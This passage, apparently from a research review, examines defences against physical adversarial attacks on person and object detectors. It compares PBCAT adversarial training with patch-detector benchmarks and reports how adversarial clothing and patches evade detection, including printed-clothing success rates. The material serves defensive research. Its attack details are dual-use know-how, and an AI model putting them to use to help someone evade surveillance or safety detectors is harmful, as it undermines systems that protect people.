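Li and colleagues tested person detection against three attacks. AdvPatch is the procedure Thys and colleagues used for their cardboard patch. AdvTexture, from *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), uses an image generator to make a pattern that repeats across the cloth. AdvCaT, from *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023), optimises patterns that resemble ordinary camouflage.

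For the two textures, the researchers rendered a three-dimensional figure in the clothes against photographic backgrounds, using 376 to optimise the textures and another 130 for testing. All three attacks were adaptive. The table shows AP50 for Faster R-CNN, out of 100.

| Training | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | Clean rendered scenes | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
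| Global perturbations (AdvOD) | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The clothes defeat the ordinary detector almost completely. PBCAT closes 61% to 69% of the gap between the ordinary detector's score under each attack and PBCAT's score on clean images. Gittings and colleagues' training recovered 5% for Faster R-CNN under adaptive attack with directly optimised patches. PBCAT did far better under adaptive attack, even though the textures are less like its training attacks. Ten defences of other types, such as filters that mask suspicious regions, all scored 6.0 or less on both textures.

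The comparison leaves out earlier patch-training methods. Li and colleagues say these were made for classifiers and would be hard to adapt, but Metzen and colleagues had already used one to harden a traffic-light detector. Li and colleagues also describe only one way of running each adaptive attack, and a different set-up might have lowered the scores. The results show no obvious sign of gradient masking. The PBCAT version scored 90.9 and 86.3 against patches from two other methods, optimised on the ordinary detector, so these transfer attacks did less damage than the adaptive one, as expected without gradient masking.

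The paper also gives two scores for what appears to be the same detector under AdvTexture: 60.2 in the main results and 63.3 in two of the ablations (experiments that remove or change one part of a method). Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. It is too small to affect the comparison with AdvOD, but other differences of about three points in these results should probably not carry much weight.

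PBCAT's advantage over AdvOD was smaller when Li and colleagues attacked all 80 COCO classes with small patches covering 1% to 5% of each object's box. Faster R-CNN scored 18.4 with ordinary training, 30.7 with AdvOD and 37.8 with PBCAT. On two other detectors, PBCAT beat AdvOD by only about one point.

### Which parts of the training mattered

The ablations show that PBCAT's success with textures did not come from patch training alone. All scores are for Faster R-CNN under adaptive attack.

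| Attacks used in training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Global perturbations (AdvOD) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches and global perturbations | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Random sub-patches and global perturbations | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| High-gradient sub-patches and global perturbations (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 or 63.3 | 56.4 |

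Training on square patches alone gave practically no protection against the textures. More surprisingly, it gave none against AdvPatch, on which the hardened detector scored slightly lower than the ordinary one. The training patches changed pixels by at most a quarter of the brightness range, while AdvPatch can use any printable colour, so the weaker training attack may explain part of the failure.

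Adding global perturbations to the square patches helped against all three attacks. Compared with AdvOD, which uses only global perturbations, the combination did better against patches but worse against both textures. AdvOD is an imperfect control because Li and colleagues used a model from the earlier project, whose recipe repeated each batch four times by default instead of eight. Still, the global perturbations seem to have provided most of the initial resistance to textures, and the square patches may have removed some of it.

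Choosing sub-patches by gradient then more than doubled the AdvTexture score. The size of this effect is hard to explain and depends on details of the method. Keeping 30% of the sub-patches instead of half lowered the AdvTexture score to 43.7, and keeping 70% lowered it to 19.0. Selecting individual pixels instead of blocks lowered it to 20.4 but raised the AdvCaT score slightly, to 59.4.

Li and colleagues report using the same attacks for these experiments as for their main results, and mention no separate attacks for choosing the settings. If they chose half of 64 sub-patches because it scored best on these attacks, the textures influenced the detector's design even though it wasn't trained on them. A fourth kind of texture, held back until the settings were fixed, would have given a more reliable estimate of how well the detector handles unfamiliar textures.

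### Larger patches in training

A developer might try larger patches if small ones don't prepare a detector for a whole adversarial outfit. Li and colleagues compared three patch sizes, using 16 sub-patches per square instead of 64.

| Side of the patch, relative to the box's diagonal | Share of a square box inside the patch | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 16% | 78.3 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
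| 42% | 36% | 80.4 | 49.1 | 38.5 |
| 57% | 64% | 63.4 | 24.6 | 43.6 |

The medium patch size was slightly better against patches but worse against camouflage. Doubling the patch's side from the smallest size halved the AdvTexture score and reduced resistance to AdvPatch. Li and colleagues call this a training collapse. They guess that the model may lack the capacity to learn from such strong attacks, or that a large patch may destroy too much information about the object.

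The second explanation seems less likely in this experiment if the other settings stayed the same. PBCAT keeps only half of the sub-patches, so even the largest patch altered about a third of a square box, and by no more than a quarter of the brightness range. Most objects should still have been recognisable. The result also doesn't look like catastrophic overfitting, because some robustness remained, though it is hard to tell without scores from during training.

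Enlarging a patch can help an attacker overcome a defence. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) enlarged AdvPatch against a defence that limits unusually strong features inside Faster R-CNN. At the usual patch size, the defended detector scored at least 53.0, compared with 37.3 for the undefended one. An adaptive attack with a patch one and a half times as wide removed this advantage. The defence does not use adversarial training, but the experiment shows that a score at one patch size is weak evidence of how a detector will perform against larger patches.

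### Results on other detectors

The same training produced quite different results on two detectors with other designs. FCOS predicts boxes in a single stage, without first proposing regions, and DN-DETR uses a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another.

| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
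| FCOS | AdvOD | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | AdvOD | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

PBCAT scored higher than AdvOD in every case, but the amount of protection is hard to predict. FCOS resisted AdvTexture far better than it resisted AdvCaT, while DN-DETR resisted AdvCaT far better and scored only 16.8 against AdvTexture. DN-DETR's result against AdvCaT would therefore have been a poor guide to how it handled AdvTexture. Training on global perturbations alone gave DN-DETR no protection against either texture and made FCOS considerably worse against patches.

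Part of the variation may come from the training settings. For these two detectors, Li and colleagues halved the patch's intensity limit to 32/255 and reduced its side length to 20% of the box's diagonal, so the results don't isolate the effect of detector design.

The three PBCAT detectors were also used to test an attacker who hardens their own model and optimises patches on it. When AdvPatch patches optimised on one hardened detector were applied to another, AP50 scores were 59.9 to 83.1, compared with 56.3 to 77.6 when each detector was attacked directly. Copying the defence was therefore not much more effective than attacking directly, at least with this patch method and these three models.

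### From rendered clothes to printed ones

Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough, because printing errors and changes in lighting usually make a physical attack less successful than its digital version. By this reasoning, a detector that resists rendered clothes should resist real ones at least as well.

The argument is reasonable for a fixed pattern, but the margin of safety depends on the attacker's skill. The AdvCaT experiments tested three sets of printed clothes on an ordinary Faster R-CNN. Clothes with random camouflage never fooled it. Clothes optimised without simulating how cloth and bodies change shape fooled it in 19.27% of cases, and clothes optimised with that simulation fooled it in 85.94%. An attacker who simulates the physical world well may therefore lose little of the attack's strength in printing.

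The argument also doesn't cover patterns stronger than those in the digital test, and AdvCaT is limited because its patterns must look like camouflage. Zhang and colleagues, who include three of PBCAT's developers, removed that requirement and optimised the clothing texture pixel by pixel. An adversarially trained Faster R-CNN from the AdvOD project then scored 5.97 under adaptive attack, compared with 93.72 when the clothes had a random texture. In the PBCAT experiments, AdvOD had scored 39.6 against AdvCaT. The two studies differ in other ways, such as image size, so the camouflage requirement may not account for the whole difference. Still, PBCAT's score of 56.4 against AdvCaT could also fall a long way against unrestricted textures, and Zhang and colleagues did not test PBCAT.

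They optimised textures for one shirt and one pair of trousers against a group of defended detectors, then printed the clothes and filmed two people turning round in them. They counted an attack as successful if the detector drew no sufficiently accurate "person" box with a confidence above 0.5. The attack succeeded in 96.06% of frames against the undefended Faster R-CNN and in more than 64% against each of nine defended versions, including the adversarially trained one. These rates depend on a confidence threshold, so they aren't directly comparable with AP50, but for these defences, the weaknesses found in digital tests also appeared with printed clothes.

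PBCAT's own physical evidence is four indoor and outdoor videos supplied by the developers of AdvTexture and AdvCaT. The ordinary Faster R-CNN often missed the people in adversarial clothes, while the PBCAT version detected them in most frames. Li and colleagues give no detection rates. They also don't say which detector the clothes were designed to fool, but nothing suggests that it was the PBCAT version. The videos are therefore best read as a transfer test, which is easier to pass than an attack aimed at the detector itself. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* describes the transfer of its patterns between detectors as "not very good". Testing the claim properly would require optimising clothes against the PBCAT detector, printing them and filming people wearing them.

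### Mixing attacks with different aims

PBCAT broadens training by combining two forms of perturbation. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, tried combining attacks that aim to cause different errors. They studied only digital attacks that alter the whole image, and chose four:

- EBAD makes a detector give objects the wrong class.
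- CAA does the same, but also exploits which objects usually appear together.
- OSFD distorts the detector's internal features and can cause any kind of error.
- PhantomSponges applies one perturbation to every image to make the detector report objects that aren't there.

Winter and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN models, already trained on COCO, on attacked PASCAL VOC photographs. Each photograph in a mixed training set appeared with only one attack, so the mixed sets were no larger than the single-attack sets. The table shows the mean AP of YOLOv3 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, out of 100. The CAA and EBAD columns use the strongest version of each attack in the experiment, and the OSFD column uses attacks made on YOLOv3.

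| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean photographs | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

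Training on the mixture gave the best overall protection. The detector's lowest score under attack was 64.8, compared with 53.5 after training on OSFD alone and 49.4 after training on EBAD alone. Its score on clean images was only half a point lower than with OSFD training. Faster R-CNN showed the same pattern, scoring 51.5 against EBAD after training on OSFD alone and 62.1 after training on the mixture.

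Much of that improvement came on attacks in the mixture, so the results for CAA and PhantomSponges, which were left out, are more relevant to generalisation. The detector trained on the mixture scored 69.6 against CAA, higher than the detector trained on CAA itself. But CAA is a mislabelling attack, like EBAD, which was in the mixture. Against PhantomSponges, whose aim differs from that of both attacks in the mixture, the mixture-trained detector scored 67.4, only 3.7 points above the original detector. Training on PhantomSponges itself gave 73.0.

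Another detector, trained on a mixture of 75% OSFD and 25% CAA, scored 58.4 against EBAD, which it had not trained on. That was better than training on OSFD alone (53.5) but worse than training on CAA alone (60.6).

The strength of the training attack mattered at least as much as the mixture. When Winter and colleagues raised EBAD's pixel limit from 10 to 50 on the 0–255 scale, the detector's score against CAA rose from 38.1 to 66.8. Its score on clean images fell from 75.4 to 68.7, and the stronger attack visibly distorted the training images. Replacing attacked images with clean ones weakened the defence. When CAA was applied to only a quarter of the training images, the score against OSFD was 23.0, compared with 53.0 when it was applied to all of them.

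These scores may overstate protection against an attacker who adapts. Winter and colleagues tested the hardened detectors on the same set of attacks as the original detectors and do not describe optimising new attacks against the hardened versions. The benchmark also excludes patches and physical attacks, because researchers measure patches by properties such as size and appearance, which are hard to compare with faint changes to a whole image. The benchmark's ranking of training mixtures may therefore not hold for patches or physical attacks.

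### What kind of breadth helps

Bayer and colleagues and Metzen and colleagues both found that training on more patches helped against patches of the same kind, but neither team tested it against textures. In the PBCAT ablation, training on patches alone gave almost no protection against adversarial clothing, even though the attack kept changing throughout training. *TRACE*, a fine-tuning method for patch defence, is based on a similar view, that conventional adversarial training often overfits to specific patches. These results do not measure how useful a varied collection, such as the one Zheng and colleagues built, is for patch detectors.

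Evidence is mixed on whether varying the attack's objective during training improves generalisation. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on a particular attack objective, perturbation limit and loss, which may limit how well it transfers. But changing the objective alone made little difference in experiments by Li, Chen and Hu. They re-tested MTD, which attacks either the class or the box position of each object, whichever gives the larger loss, and CWAT, which balances the attack across classes. With Faster R-CNN and an ordinary backbone, MTD scored 20.7 and CWAT 20.8 under the class-balanced attack, while training against the detector's plain loss scored 21.8.

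The two attacks in the more successful mixture, OSFD and EBAD, differ in method and perturbation strength as well as in aim. OSFD changes each pixel by at most 7 on the 0–255 scale, and EBAD by up to 50. Winter and colleagues attribute the gain to the different aims, but their experiment can't separate the effect of aim from the effects of method and strength.

The evidence for varying the form of the perturbation is strongest for texture attacks, against which PBCAT did better than training on either patches or global perturbations alone. Simply combining the two was not enough, though, because a detector trained on square patches with global perturbations resisted textures less well than AdvOD. Coverage may matter more than variety, since a global perturbation attacks every part of the body at once. That would fit the theory of Dai and colleagues, but none of these experiments measured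 how far an attacker could move the detector's features.

Detectors can also be trained directly on textures, but Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing* that they can then learn the same shortcut as with patches, treating the texture itself as a sign of a person. AT-Mix, a comparison method, had a false-positive rate of 46.9% on textures without people. Their method, InsCAT, reduced this to 7.3% by making the features of a person in adversarial clothing resemble those of the same person in ordinary clothing, and differ from those of the texture alone. Against eight independently generated textures in rendered street scenes, InsCAT had an average AP of 82.3, 11.1 points above the best alternative.

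PBCAT could have the same weakness, because it places patches only inside the bounding boxes of real objects. A hardened detector that recognises someone in adversarial clothes might also report a person when the same clothes are hanging on a rail. Li and colleagues report no test on images that show adversarial textures without people.

No other research group appears to have published a re-test of PBCAT. An obvious re-test would run Zhang and colleagues' unrestricted clothing attack on the Faster R-CNN trained with PBCAT, and would also show the detector the same textures on empty backgrounds. Both teams have released their code.

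## Patch detectors trained on large collections of generated patches

A developer can add a patch detector to a system without retraining the object detector, but if the patch detector misses a patch, the object detector remains as vulnerable as before. If it mistakes a person for a patch, the system blacks out the person. Training on a large, varied collection of patches should make unfamiliar ones easier to recognise. It did in the largest test so far, but that result comes from three held-out patches, and nobody had optimised them against the retrained defence.

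### How Segment and Complete works

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) described a defence, SAC, that many later studies use as a baseline. A small network called a segmenter estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch and marks the pixels above 0.5. An attacker could disturb this output and leave holes in it, so a second step fills in the shape before the software blacks it out.

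To train the segmenter, Liu and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN on COCO photographs and saved 55,000 attacked images, each with one patch of 100 by 100 pixels. They trained on 50,000 of these and kept the rest for validation. The images stayed fixed, so the segmenter could learn only what patches from that one attack looked like. The researchers then trained it for one more pass on patches optimised against the segmenter itself:

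$$\min_\theta\; \lambda\,\mathbb E_{x}\,\ell\big(S_\theta(x),0\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E_{x,l}\max_P \ell\big(S_\theta(A(x,l,P)),M\big)$$

$S_\theta$ is the segmenter, $A$ pastes patch $P$ onto image $x$ at location $l$, $M$ is the true outline of the patch, and $\ell$ measures how far the segmenter's pixel probabilities are from the truth. The first term trains the segmenter to mark nothing on clean images, and the second trains it to mark the patch it currently handles worst. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.3. The object detector doesn't appear in the formula, so the same segmenter can work with different detectors.

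Shape completion assumes that the patch is a square of one of a few sizes. For each size $s$, the software tries a square at every position and masks each one that disagrees with the segmenter's marks on at most $\gamma s^2$ pixels. With $\gamma=0.3$ and a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, the segmenter can mislabel 3,000 pixels and the mask will still cover the whole patch. In practice, the software starts with $\gamma=0.1$ and raises it until at least one square qualifies. The guarantee therefore depends on the search not stopping early at a wrong square, and it does not cover a segmenter that misses the patch almost completely.

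### How much the fixed collection contributed

Liu and colleagues also tested partial versions of the defence. The table shows mean AP50 on COCO, out of 100, under adaptive attacks with patches of 100 by 100 pixels.

| Defence | Mean AP50 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training of the object detector | 18.6 |
| Segmenter trained on the fixed images | 18.7 |
| The same, then trained on attacks against itself | 40.5 |
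| The same, with shape completion (full SAC) | 44.0 |

The clean score was 49.0 with or without SAC. Training on 50,000 generated images closed only 12% of the gap between 14.4 and 49.0, and the extra pass of adversarial training brought the total to 75%. So a large collection alone was a weak defence once the attacker adapted, at least when every patch in it came from the same method. The adversarially trained object detector did no better and lost nine points on clean images, though Liu and colleagues could run only ten passes of training and say that longer training might have helped.

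The full defence also worked against patches shaped like circles, triangles and other shapes that were not in its training data, and scored above 40 on COCO against two other attack methods. One of these, MIM, is closely related to the training attack but adds momentum to its steps, so it was a fairly mild test of generalisation. SAC also worked on photographs of printed patches when Liu and colleagues trained a segmenter on such photographs. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 7.97% to 2.17%, but with 138 photographs that is a drop from 11 successful attacks to 3.

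Feng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, got much worse results. They retrained SAC on patches from two methods and measured how well it told attacked images from clean ones, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. SAC scored 0.828 on attacks they counted as known and 0.037 on unknown ones, which included natural-looking patches. Given how few clean images it flagged, those scores imply it found about 71% of the known attacks and 2% of the unknown ones.

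SAC struggled even with new patches from AdvPatch, one of the two methods it had trained on. It scored 0.952 on digital images for YOLOv2, but 0.347 when the attacker made a separate patch for each image, and zero on 280 photographs of printed patches. Feng and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, so they had little reason to get the best results from SAC. Still, judging by these scores, its segmenter seems to have memorised its training patches.

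### The ICCV 2025 benchmark

Zheng and colleagues tried to fix this by building a varied collection of patches. Its 13 attack methods are less diverse than they may seem, because three are versions of T-SEA that differ in how they update the pixels, and two come from the adversarial-texture project. Eight methods each produced one patch for each of the 11 object detectors, making 88 patches, and the other five methods produced six more. The researchers applied each patch to 1,000 photographs from the test sets of INRIA Person and COCO, producing 94,000 images. For hiding attacks, they put the patch on every labelled person.

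They first tested nine uncertified defences as published, and compared them separately with the two certified ones. The table shows AP50 for detecting people. The first two columns of scores cover hiding attacks on the 11 detectors, which averaged 92.70 on clean images with no defence.

| Defence | How it finds patches | Mean | Lowest | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Segmenter trained on patches | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 |
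| Ad-YOLO | Extra "patch" class in a YOLO detector | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 |
| NAPGuard | Detector trained on patches | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 |
| PAD | Looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 |
| NutNet | Learns to reconstruct clean images and masks what it reconstructs badly | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 |
| DIFFender | Compares the image with a diffusion model's expectations | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 |
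| LGS | Looks for abrupt changes between pixels | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 |
| Zmask | Looks for unusually strong features inside the network | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 |
| Jedi | Looks for regions of high entropy | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 |

NutNet had the best mean and the best worst case without being trained on patches. PAD, which uses a general-purpose segmentation model and also needs no such training, came close but took about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for live video. SAC was the fastest of the nine.

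The gain from each defence is harder to determine because Zheng and colleagues report two different undefended baselines. SAC appears to double the score when compared with their undefended average of 30.74. In their separate results for five attacks, the undefended detectors averaged 51.9 and SAC 61.0, a gain of only about nine points. The two baselines probably cover different mixes of attacks.

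Most patch detectors were developed against hiding attacks, but some also stopped a patch meant to make a detector report a person who wasn't there. Zheng and colleagues found that this patch produced a false "person" AP50 of 35.43 on YOLOv2 (lower is better for the defender). NutNet and PAD reduced it to zero, NAPGuard to 1.04, and SAC only to 18.23. With Ad-YOLO it was still 35.13, because Ad-YOLO's model also detects people and classified the patch as a person.

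### Retraining on the new collection

Zheng and colleagues then retrained the three defences that learn from examples of patches. They kept two hiding attacks out of the training data: AdvCloak, from the "invisibility cloak" study, and AdvTshirt, made for printed T-shirts. The table shows AP50 before and after retraining.

| Attack | In the training data? | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
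| T-SEA | Yes | 51.82 → 71.61 | 66.61 → 72.47 | 83.61 → 86.31 |
| TC-EGA | Yes | 58.16 → 71.36 | 63.49 → 70.91 | 68.51 → 85.30 |
| AdvPatch | Yes | 56.53 → 73.29 | 65.54 → 72.07 | 78.45 → 85.10 |
| GNAP | Yes | 70.03 → 76.86 | 72.94 → 78.52 | 78.96 → 85.42 |
| DM-NAP | Yes | 68.50 → 76.48 | 69.26 → 76.83 | 71.37 → 85.71 |
| AdvCloak | No | 4.17 → 71.29 | 18.29 → 22.36 | 52.21 → 73.16 |
| AdvTshirt | No | 34.27 → 64.47 | 8.19 → 37.53 | 50.21 → 70.89 |

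The average improvement over all 21 comparisons is 15.09 points, the figure in the paper's abstract. The average gain was 9.6 points on the five attacks in the training data and 28.7 points on the two held-out attacks. The gain was larger on the held-out attacks mainly because the original defences had done so badly against them.

SAC improved most. It scored 71.29 against AdvCloak, which is as good as its scores against attacks it had trained on. It also beat two defences that don't learn from patches, NutNet and PAD, for which Zheng and colleagues report 64.14 and 59.04 on the same attack. NAPGuard scored about 85 or 86 on every attack in the training data but 71 to 73 on the held-out ones, so some of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar patches remained. Ad-YOLO barely improved against AdvCloak. Its developers had already trained it by alternating between making new patches and updating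 the model, so neither that procedure nor a varied collection of patches was enough to make this design generalise.

These results are the best evidence that training on many generated patches helps a patch detector recognise patches from a new method, but they cover at most three patches from outside the training data. The researchers made AdvCloak patches for only two detectors and an AdvTshirt patch for one. Despite their names, both attacks appear in the benchmark as patches pasted onto people, and Zheng and colleagues leave attacks that cover clothes or cars to future work. In the PBCAT experiments, defences that mask suspicious regions gave almost no protection against whole adversarial outfits.

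The training and test images also used the same 1,000 photographs, and the same software pasted all the patches. A patch detector could therefore have learnt to spot the edges or uniform sharpness left by digital pasting, which a photograph of a printed patch would lack. It is unknown whether this happened, but Feng and colleagues' retrained SAC scored 0.952 on digital AdvPatch images and zero on printed ones.

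### Size or variety

Zheng and colleagues compared their collection, APDE, with two earlier ones. GAP has 25 patches in 9,266 images, and APRICOT has 60 printed patches in 1,011 photographs. NAPGuard's original version had already been trained on GAP, so there is no separate score for retraining it on GAP.

| Training collection | SAC: AdvCloak | SAC: AdvTshirt | Ad-YOLO: AdvCloak | Ad-YOLO: AdvTshirt | NAPGuard: AdvCloak | NAPGuard: AdvTshirt |
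|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.17 | 34.27 | 18.29 | 8.19 | 52.21 | 50.21 |
| APRICOT | – | – | 14.43 | 17.31 | 43.85 | 41.27 |
| GAP | 63.19 | 45.06 | 21.04 | 29.83 | – | – |
| APDE | 71.29 | 64.47 | 22.36 | 37.53 | 73.16 | 70.89 |

GAP has about a tenth as many images as APDE, but training SAC on GAP gave 88% of the improvement that training on APDE gave against AdvCloak, and 36% against AdvTshirt. More patches and images seem to help, by an amount that depends on the attack.

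Training on APRICOT made NAPGuard worse, even though APRICOT has more than twice as many patches as GAP. But APRICOT has fewer images, and they are photographs of printed patches, whereas the test patches were digital. Either difference could explain the result. Testing whether the variety of patches or the number of images matters would require training on the same number of images with, say, 10, 30 and 90 patches.

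### Why natural-looking patches are harder to find

Two of the attacks in the benchmark, GNAP and DM-NAP, produce pictures of dogs. GNAP searches the outputs of a generative adversarial network. DM-NAP uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in small steps. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) start with a picture the model makes from a text description. In each round, they add noise to the picture, have the model remove it in three steps using the same description, and paste the result onto photographs of people. They then adjust the picture to lower the object detector's confidence in the most obvious person. Having the model redraw the dog in every round keeps it looking like a dog.

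The disguise has a cost. With no defence, Zheng and colleagues measured an AP50 of 33.89 under AdvPatch but 73.48 under GNAP and 71.23 under DM-NAP, so the natural-looking patches hid far fewer people. (The defences' scores below differ slightly from those before retraining, probably because the retraining test used only part of the images.)

| Attack | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
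|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 33.89 | 52.37 | 74.36 | 68.36 | 72.32 |
| T-SEA | 36.57 | 48.79 | 79.21 | 73.55 | 68.03 |
| GNAP | 73.48 | 73.47 | 81.26 | 83.15 | 80.50 |
| DM-NAP | 71.23 | 71.42 | 74.01 | 84.59 | 81.32 |

Weak attacks leave less damage to repair, which explains some of the small gains in the last two rows, but not all. Measured against the clean average of 92.70, NAPGuard repaired about 69% of the damage from AdvPatch and 13% of the damage from DM-NAP. SAC repaired almost none of the damage from either dog patch.

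Zheng and colleagues measured the frequencies in ordinary and natural-looking patches and found little difference. Earlier researchers had thought that ordinary patches stand out because they are full of high frequencies, meaning fine detail and sharp edges, while natural-looking ones blend in. Zheng and colleagues then compared the patches by Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features an image-recognition network extracts. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, their supplement gives distances of 57 to 75 between different ordinary attacks and 149 to 173 between ordinary and natural-looking ones. A defence trained mostly on ordinary patches would therefore have had few training examples that resembled the dogs.

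TC-EGA patches made against YOLOv2 are an exception that supports this explanation. They don't look natural, but they were also far from the other ordinary patches, at distances of 142 and 163. NAPGuard also did poorly on them, scoring 47.48, compared with 72.87 on T-SEA. A patch's resemblance to the training patches seems to matter more than its resemblance to a photograph.

The retraining result is consistent with the same explanation, since NAPGuard's score against DM-NAP rose from 71.37 to 85.71 once the collection included such patches. But both held-out hiding attacks were ordinary optimised patterns, so the benchmark doesn't test the retrained defences against a natural-looking attack absent from their training data. That is probably the most important test of how well they would work against an attacker with an up-to-date image generator.

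### Finding the patch and protecting the person

Developers have often judged patch detectors by how accurately they locate patches. Zheng and colleagues found that this accuracy is a poor guide to how well the detectors protect people. NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other defence, but NutNet, whose accuracy was only average, let the fewest attacks succeed.

Under the T-SEA attack, the masks from Ad-YOLO and PAD overlapped the true patches almost equally, with IoUs of 0.22 and 0.24, but the object detectors scored 56.30 with Ad-YOLO and 73.55 with PAD.

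For example, if a patch has 1,000 pixels, a mask that covers all of it plus 3,000 pixels of empty wall has an IoU of 0.25, and so does a mask that covers a quarter of the patch and nothing else. The larger mask removes the attack and hides nothing the detector needs, while the smaller one leaves most of the pattern in place. PAD tends to err by masking too much background. If the extra 3,000 pixels had covered the person's head and legs instead of wall, the IoU would still be 0.25, but the detector would have little of the person left to find.

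The defences also located large patches more accurately than small ones but were less effective against them, presumably because a large patch still hides much of the person even when masked correctly. A fair test must therefore measure whether the object detector finds the person after masking.

### The test with printed patches

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 of the patches and photographed them with a phone, which gave 540 frames at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, five light levels and angles from −90° to 90°. The attacks became weaker with distance, and AP rose from about 60% at 3 metres to 85% at 9 metres. Protection improved in brighter light. It was worst when the patch was within 30° of facing the camera directly, which is where an attacker would usually want it, and AP there was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles.

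Defences that did well on digital images generally did well here too. The main exception was PAD, which removed the patches but often mistook people for patches and removed them too, so the object detector could not find them. PAD looks for regions that differ in meaning and appearance from their surroundings, as a person in front of a plain background does. It had lowered AP50 by only 1.3 points on clean digital images, so the problem was hard to predict from that test.

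The test used 18 frames per patch, too few to cover every combination of distance, light and angle, and it doesn't show how the retrained defences handle printed patches.

### What adaptive attacks did

For SAC and four other defences, Zheng and colleagues repeated the adaptive attacks that the defences' developers had described. For Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, they added the patch detector's output to the attacker's objective, so that patches were optimised to fool the object detector and evade the patch detector. In their main results, SAC was easy to bypass. Among the defences that detect or segment patches, only PAD was largely unaffected.

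SAC's failure conflicts with the small drop, from 45.0 to 44.0, that Liu and colleagues reported when they attacked the whole pipeline, but the set-ups differed a good deal. Liu and colleagues put one square patch at a random place in each image to disrupt all the detector's output, whereas the benchmark used patches on every person, at sizes that varied with the person, to hide people. AdvCloak had already reduced the original SAC to 4.17 without adapting to it, so SAC was fragile outside its own test conditions.

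PAD's result is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. Zheng and colleagues couldn't compute gradients through its segmentation model, so they attacked indirectly, by making the patch resemble its surroundings in content and texture. Attacks without useful gradients often fail for that reason alone, as Athalye and colleagues showed with defences for classifiers. An attacker could instead approximate the gradients, or test patches and observe the results, although 1,000 tests at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours. The same doubt applies to DIFFender, whose resistance Zheng and colleagues attribute to the randomness of its diffusion model.

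Neither the paper nor its supplement reports an adaptive attack on the retrained versions of SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard. The rise from 4.17 to 71.29 therefore shows that SAC now handles an unfamiliar attack method designed without taking the defence into account. It does not show how SAC would perform against a patch optimised against the retrained segmenter.

The evidence suggests that the score would fall a long way. All three defences were vulnerable to adaptive attacks in their original form, and retraining them on new data did not change how they work. Liu and colleagues found that a segmenter trained on 50,000 fixed images, close to the number in the benchmark's training set, gave little protection under adaptive attack until they also trained it on attacks against itself. A more varied collection might help more, since those images all came from a single method. The obvious experiment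 is to train a segmenter on the 94 patches, then on fresh attacks against it, and test the result with adaptive attacks.

### Seen and unseen patches with added noise

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained each patch detector on only one patch and tested it on that patch or on nine others. They pasted the ten patches, taken from an earlier benchmark, onto 2,000 photographs from COCO and 2,000 from ImageNet, and set aside 40% of the images for testing. Some tests also used images with random noise, which was absent from training.

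Each detector used a ready-made network, either the convolutional VGG16 or a vision transformer (ViT), to turn an image into a list of features, and a standard classifier to label the image as clean or patched. The table gives accuracy with a linear classifier, averaged over the ten training patches, with COCO first and ImageNet second.

| Network | Seen patch | Seen patch, noise | Unseen patch | Unseen patch, noise |
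|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 97.8% / 97.9% | 95.9% / 94.9% | 71.2% / 69.3% | – |
| ViT | 96.8% / 96.5% | – | 79.9% / 76.9% | 73.7% / 71.3% |

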